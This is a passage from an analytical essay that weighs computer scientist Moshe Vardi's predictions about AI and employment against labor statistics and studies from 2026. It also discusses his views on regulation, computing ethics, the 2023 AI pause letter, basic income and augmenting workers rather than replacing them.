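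Vardi may also have conceded too much. His forecast was about jobs, and a proof shows what AI can do but not how many mathematicians universities will employ. Mathematicians also teach and choose which problems are worth solving, so drivers could still lose their jobs before mathematicians do.

### Has AI cost people jobs?

The American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Unemployment was only 4.0 percent, but the November data illustrate why Vardi has long distrusted the unemployment rate. It fell because people left the labor force, which Rainey reports had shrunk by 1 million in a year.

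Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics took the report as a sign that the economy was at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union thought it showed an economy stuck in "low hire, low fire". Vardi would expect a shrinking labor force if machines were pushing people out, but retirement or lower immigration would shrink it too.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) comes closer to testing his objection. It covers Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in the summer of 2026. Besides the officially unemployed, Fairlie and Wu counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate. But neither the official rate nor this broader one had risen significantly compared with earlier summers,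 older graduates or young people without degrees.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) did find an employment gap for young workers in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. In occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

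The 19 percent is the gap that opened between young employment in the exposed occupations and in the others, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed group ended with 89 and the other group with 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations. The fall in the exposed occupations came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

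Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment. Autor had a similar hunch about middle-skill workers. AI may also have caused less of the gap than its size suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show smaller differences.

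If AI is the cause, Vardi was right that office work would be affected but wrong about which workers would be hit. He expected *low-skill* white-collar jobs to go. In the payroll data, young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge written down in textbooks and procedures, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Polanyi's paradox applies within the professions too, because a new graduate can be highly skilled and still know mostly what is in the books.

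Vardi's 2016 case relied on Brynjolfsson's account of the great decoupling. In an August 2026 interview with the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Brynjolfsson said that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction". He expected much more capable AI by 2030, faster productivity growth and an unremarkable unemployment rate. He was more worried about beginners, because companies that don't hire them now will lack experienced people later.

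Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 American jobs a month, down from 16,000 two months before (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*). That is 132,000 a year in a country with roughly 158 million workers. At this pace, eliminating half of all jobs would take about 600 years.

Vardi would reply that the pace need not stay the same, which was the point of his pot of water analogy. Others in the field now expect major disruption to jobs much sooner than he does. According to Chicago Booth Review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years.

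The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory breakthrough by a company will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different. He compares AI with electricity, where discovering the principles was only the start. On his view, Vardi could be right that machines will match the human brain by 2050 but wrong to expect mass unemployment at around the same time. The employment figures so far support Narayanan's view, but they cover only the first four years after ChatGPT, and the strongest AI systems are much newer than ChatGPT.

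### Is empathy "robot-proof"?

Vardi claims that he was clearly right on one point. Joseph Aoun, the president of Northeastern University, asked in his 2017 book *Robot-Proof* how education should prepare people for a world full of robots. According to Vardi, Aoun's answer included empathy, a uniquely human talent that many jobs require. Vardi had taken the opposite view in 2016, when a Guardian reporter asked him whether emotional work would be left to people and he replied with his question about sex robots.

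Vardi told Shapira in 2026, "I was right", pointing to virtual companions. He doesn't believe they feel anything, but he thinks they can fake empathy as well as anyone. He is now convinced that sex robots will exist by 2050, because people are desperate for companionship and somebody will exploit that.

Vardi is right that machines can imitate empathy, so it is wrong to claim that only people can do work that calls for it. It is less certain that those jobs will disappear. Someone complaining about a late parcel may not care whether the sympathy is real, but a patient hearing a frightening diagnosis probably does. Vardi also says that a friendship without difficulties isn't a real one. If enough people agree with him, they will keep paying for human company, and Aoun's advice to students will prove sound. American health care added 17,000 jobs in November 2026, a month when total employment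 fell, though much of that work is also physical.

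## What has Vardi proposed that governments and computing professionals do?

Vardi has gone into much more detail about controlling technology than about supporting the people who lose their jobs to it. He has called for regulation, legal liability and a slower pace of technological development, and he has told computing professionals to ask whether their employers serve the public. His proposals on jobs are mostly goals.

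### Work and income

Most of Vardi's ideas about labor policy date from 2017, when he was preparing the Washington summit and its six issues. Davey wrote that workers at risk would need accessible training, since a truck driver will not easily become a website designer. Vardi expected retraining to get harder as AI took over more kinds of tasks. Retraining works only if it leads to a job that machines won't soon take, and Vardi forecasts that such jobs will run short in the long term.

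Davey also wrote that policymakers must make sure the market for freelance and contract work supports its workers, and reported Vardi's view that policies for growth must help the middle class get ahead. The article raised the plight of regions that lose an industry, as the Rust Belt lost much of its manufacturing. Vardi did not say how to achieve these goals, for example whether freelancers should get health insurance from the firms that hire them, or whether a town that loses its factory needs new investment or help for residents who want to move.

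Vardi told Davey that if there are too few jobs overall, the question becomes "how do we make sure that everybody can make a living?" One common answer is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In February 2016, The Independent's *Basic income may be needed to combat robot-induced unemployment* reported his view that societies may have to consider one. In the direct quotations, which come from a Huffington Post interview, he went less far, saying that if automation stops the economy from creating enough jobs, "we need to rethink the very basic structure of our economic system".

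He described the idea in more detail to ASME but did not support it any more clearly. Everyone, even a millionaire, would get about $20,000 a year in place of all existing welfare programs. He said the idea came from conservatives such as the economist Milton Friedman, who wanted to eliminate the bureaucracy that decides who gets help. But when the interviewer asked what would be wrong with not working, Vardi returned to his comparison with ancient Rome and called such a life dystopian.

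Paying $20,000 a year to each of roughly 250 million American adults would have cost $5 trillion a year, at a time when the entire federal budget was under $4 trillion. An economy run largely by machines might be able to afford that, but the government would probably have to tax the machines' owners, and Vardi has not said how it should do so.

Vardi is not known to have endorsed a basic income, shorter working hours or any particular tax. Shorter hours would arguably address his worries better than a basic income, because he thinks work gives life meaning. If machines took over half the work in an office of 100 people, the employer could keep all 100 at half their hours instead of keeping 50 at full hours. Everyone would still have a job, though somebody would have to make up the lost pay.

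### Laws or ethics?

Vardi is more definite about regulation. In March 2018 the public learned that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political purposes without the users' consent, and the Boston Globe declared an ethics crisis in computer science. Vardi disagreed, writing in his January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, that it was "a public policy crisis".

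Vardi's model for regulation was car safety. Ford began making the Model T in 1908, and crashes followed. The fatality rate has since fallen for more than a century, which Vardi credited to safer cars and roads, driver's licenses and drunk-driving laws rather than to ethics training for drivers. He argued similarly that ethical qualms will not make companies give up a legal and profitable business, such as collecting personal data to sell advertising, and that society should pass laws against the business if it finds it offensive. The industry had long complained that regulation stifles innovation. Vardi replied that "the whole point of regulation is to chill certain kinds of innovation", though he admitted that regulation can be a blunt instrument.

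Vardi changed his mind about ethics in stages. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, a column from about 2022, he called the data-collection business legal but unethical. He also pointed out that Google was funding the $1 million prize for the Turing Award, ACM's own highest honor. In December 2024, he published *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*.

Vardi withdrew only his denial that computing had an ethics crisis. He still wrote that he had been right to advocate laws. He then asked whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech, and answered, "It depends." ACM's code of ethics says that computing professionals should consistently support the public good. Vardi thought most people would agree that a job at a tobacco company does not meet that standard. His example from technology was Uber under Travis Kalanick. The company skirted regulations during that period, and Vardi wrote that many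 employees knew of the misconduct and stayed.

Vardi concluded that there is a crisis because workers at these companies "do not seem to be asking themselves hard questions". He stated this as his belief and cited no survey. He also gave no rule for when an employee should object, resign or go to the press.

Still, the Uber case supports his new position, for a reason he did not state. Uber was already getting around the rules, so more rules might not have stopped it, and the public learned many of the details only in 2022, when a whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 files. Boeing is a similar case. In Barbara Steffen's 2025 interview with him, *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi*, Vardi recalled that Boeing cut corners on the 737 MAX and that hundreds of people died. Aviation has some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, but regulators still depend on engineers to report what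 they know.

### The two statements of 2023

Vardi signed two public statements about AI in 2023. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 22 that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The second was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

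Neither signature is a good guide to what Vardi believes. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many tech leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Reservations were common among the 37 people Struckman and Kupiec heard from, and almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause. The organizers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was fine for signatories not to agree with them completely.

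Vardi told the Houston Press that the letter was about "our social, economic and political environment for innovation", rather than a fault in the technology. He gave Shapira a similar reason for signing the extinction statement. He said that profit was driving AI development without regulation, and that there was no liability because users waive it when they click to accept a product's terms. He wanted society to have some control over the technology, and was willing to sign statements without agreeing with every line.

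This explanation fits the pause letter much better than the extinction statement. That statement is one line long and mentions neither profit nor liability, and Vardi puts the chance of extinction by 2050 below one percent. A small risk could still deserve priority, and he told Shapira that he would not drive from Houston to Austin if the trip carried a one percent risk of death. But he did not give that as his reason for signing.

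Several passages in the pause letter are close to Vardi's concerns. The text in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* calls for liability for harm caused by AI and for well-funded institutions to cope with economic disruption. The letter also included the question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?", which appears in Microsoft's *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2024).

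The letter did not slow the spread of AI. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had adopted the technology even faster.

### Slowing down

Vardi told Steffen that his vision for AI was to "slow down". He wanted people to discuss the benefits and risks of a technology before companies release it, and he wanted "forward-looking laws", so that courts don't have to work out liability afterwards. He said a regulatory agency for AI should include lawyers and philosophers as well as AI experts, because technologists don't understand enough about society. His model had changed from the car to nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, where, as he tells it, people saw the danger immediately and put regulations in place.

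The new comparison, with cars, suits his argument better because Congress did not set general safety standards for them until 1966, 58 years after the first Model T, and Vardi now wants to avoid that kind of delay. But regulating early requires foreseeing the harm, and he doubts that scientists and engineers are the best people to do that. He would rather ask the writers of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

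Delay can also be deadly. Vardi had expected a COVID vaccine to take five years, but it took about one. He told Steffen that five years of the pandemic would have been disastrous. He wants to slow down only "risky innovation", but he has not explained how an agency would recognize it in advance.

### Would such rules protect jobs?

Liability and safety rules deal mainly with technology that goes wrong, so they do little about the job losses Vardi fears from technology that works. Car safety laws, for example, did not protect the jobs of people who drove horse-drawn cabs. Similarly, if a company replaces an assistant with software that schedules meetings perfectly, the assistant loses a salary, but nobody is injured and there is nothing to sue over.

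Safety rules could even speed up automation. Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that regulation aimed at safety "induces trust and helps the market". An employer who trusts an AI system is more likely to use it for work that people do now.

Slowing AI down could also help workers by giving them time. Suppose people in an occupation work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. If employers stop hiring, retirement halves the occupation in 20 years without layoffs. If employers want to halve it in five years, only one worker in eight will have retired by then, so three-quarters of the cuts must be layoffs. A six-month pause would therefore make almost no difference, but a slowdown lasting a decade or more could spare many people. It would not help the young people whom nobody is hiring.

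### Helping workers instead of replacing them

Augmentation relates more directly to the problem of jobs. Vardi told Shapira that the idea goes back to the philosopher Leibniz in the 17th century, and that Steve Jobs called the personal computer a bicycle for the mind.

Vardi also wants society to have more say in what AI is used for. He told Blizovsky in October 2026 that he would vote "with twenty fingers" for curing cancer, if the cost and environmental impact were justifiable. He contrasted companies' incentive to increase profits with having society decide which goals deserve investment. But using AI to seek a cure for cancer, though valuable, would not stop a hospital from also using it to replace its billing staff.

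Autor, the economist whose optimism Vardi bet against in 2015, has a more detailed plan for augmentation. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) proposed using AI to help people without elite training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and other professionals. His model is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe medication, which only doctors used to do. The number of American nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900.

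Autor cites studies in which AI helped the least skilled workers most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave half of a group of professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks. Those with access finished in 40 percent less time, and the weakest writers among them did about as well as the median writer without it. In a study of customer service agents, novices with an AI tool reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten. But in another experiment, AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, because they often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

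The main objection is that firms can still profit from replacing people. In Rice University's *Robotic technology could hamper Trump's plan to add jobs* (2016), Vardi said it "makes more economic sense for companies to employ machines than people", especially in the jobs that traditionally sustained the middle class. Even a tool that helps workers can lead to job losses. If novices become as good as veterans in three months, a call center can manage with fewer veterans, and if everyone handles more calls, it may need fewer people overall.

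Pay is another difficulty. Autor explains that expertise pays well only when it is necessary and scarce, which is why air traffic controllers earn nearly four times as much as crossing guards. If AI lets many more people do skilled work, the skill becomes less scarce and may pay less. Nurse practitioners are still scarce because they need a master's degree and certification. They also won their role through a long fight with the American Medical Association over what the law allowed them to do. AI by itself would not give other workers scarce credentials or expand what the law allows them to do.

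Evidence since 2024 also raises doubts about Autor's plan. The 2026 payroll data suggest that companies are hiring fewer beginners, though one might expect them to hire more if AI helps beginners most.

Autor calls his proposal "a claim about what is attainable", not a forecast, and he concedes that automation has recently been outpacing the creation of new work. He and Vardi both think the outcome depends on incentives and institutions. But Autor in his essay, like Vardi in his interviews, proposes no specific tax or subsidy that would make helping a worker more profitable than replacing one.

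### Advice to students

Vardi advises doctoral students to be flexible and nimble because he is unsure of his own predictions. In the interview with Blizovsky, he did not promise that any profession would be safe. The advice is honest but hard to follow after five years on a narrow subject.

It could also do harm if students took it as a reason to avoid specializing. Autor points out that a YouTube video about replacing a fuse box is useful to someone who already knows how to handle high voltage, but an amateur who follows it could get a nasty shock. He expects AI similarly to help most where people already have a foundation of training. If he is right, students will benefit more from being flexible once they have learned one subject well.
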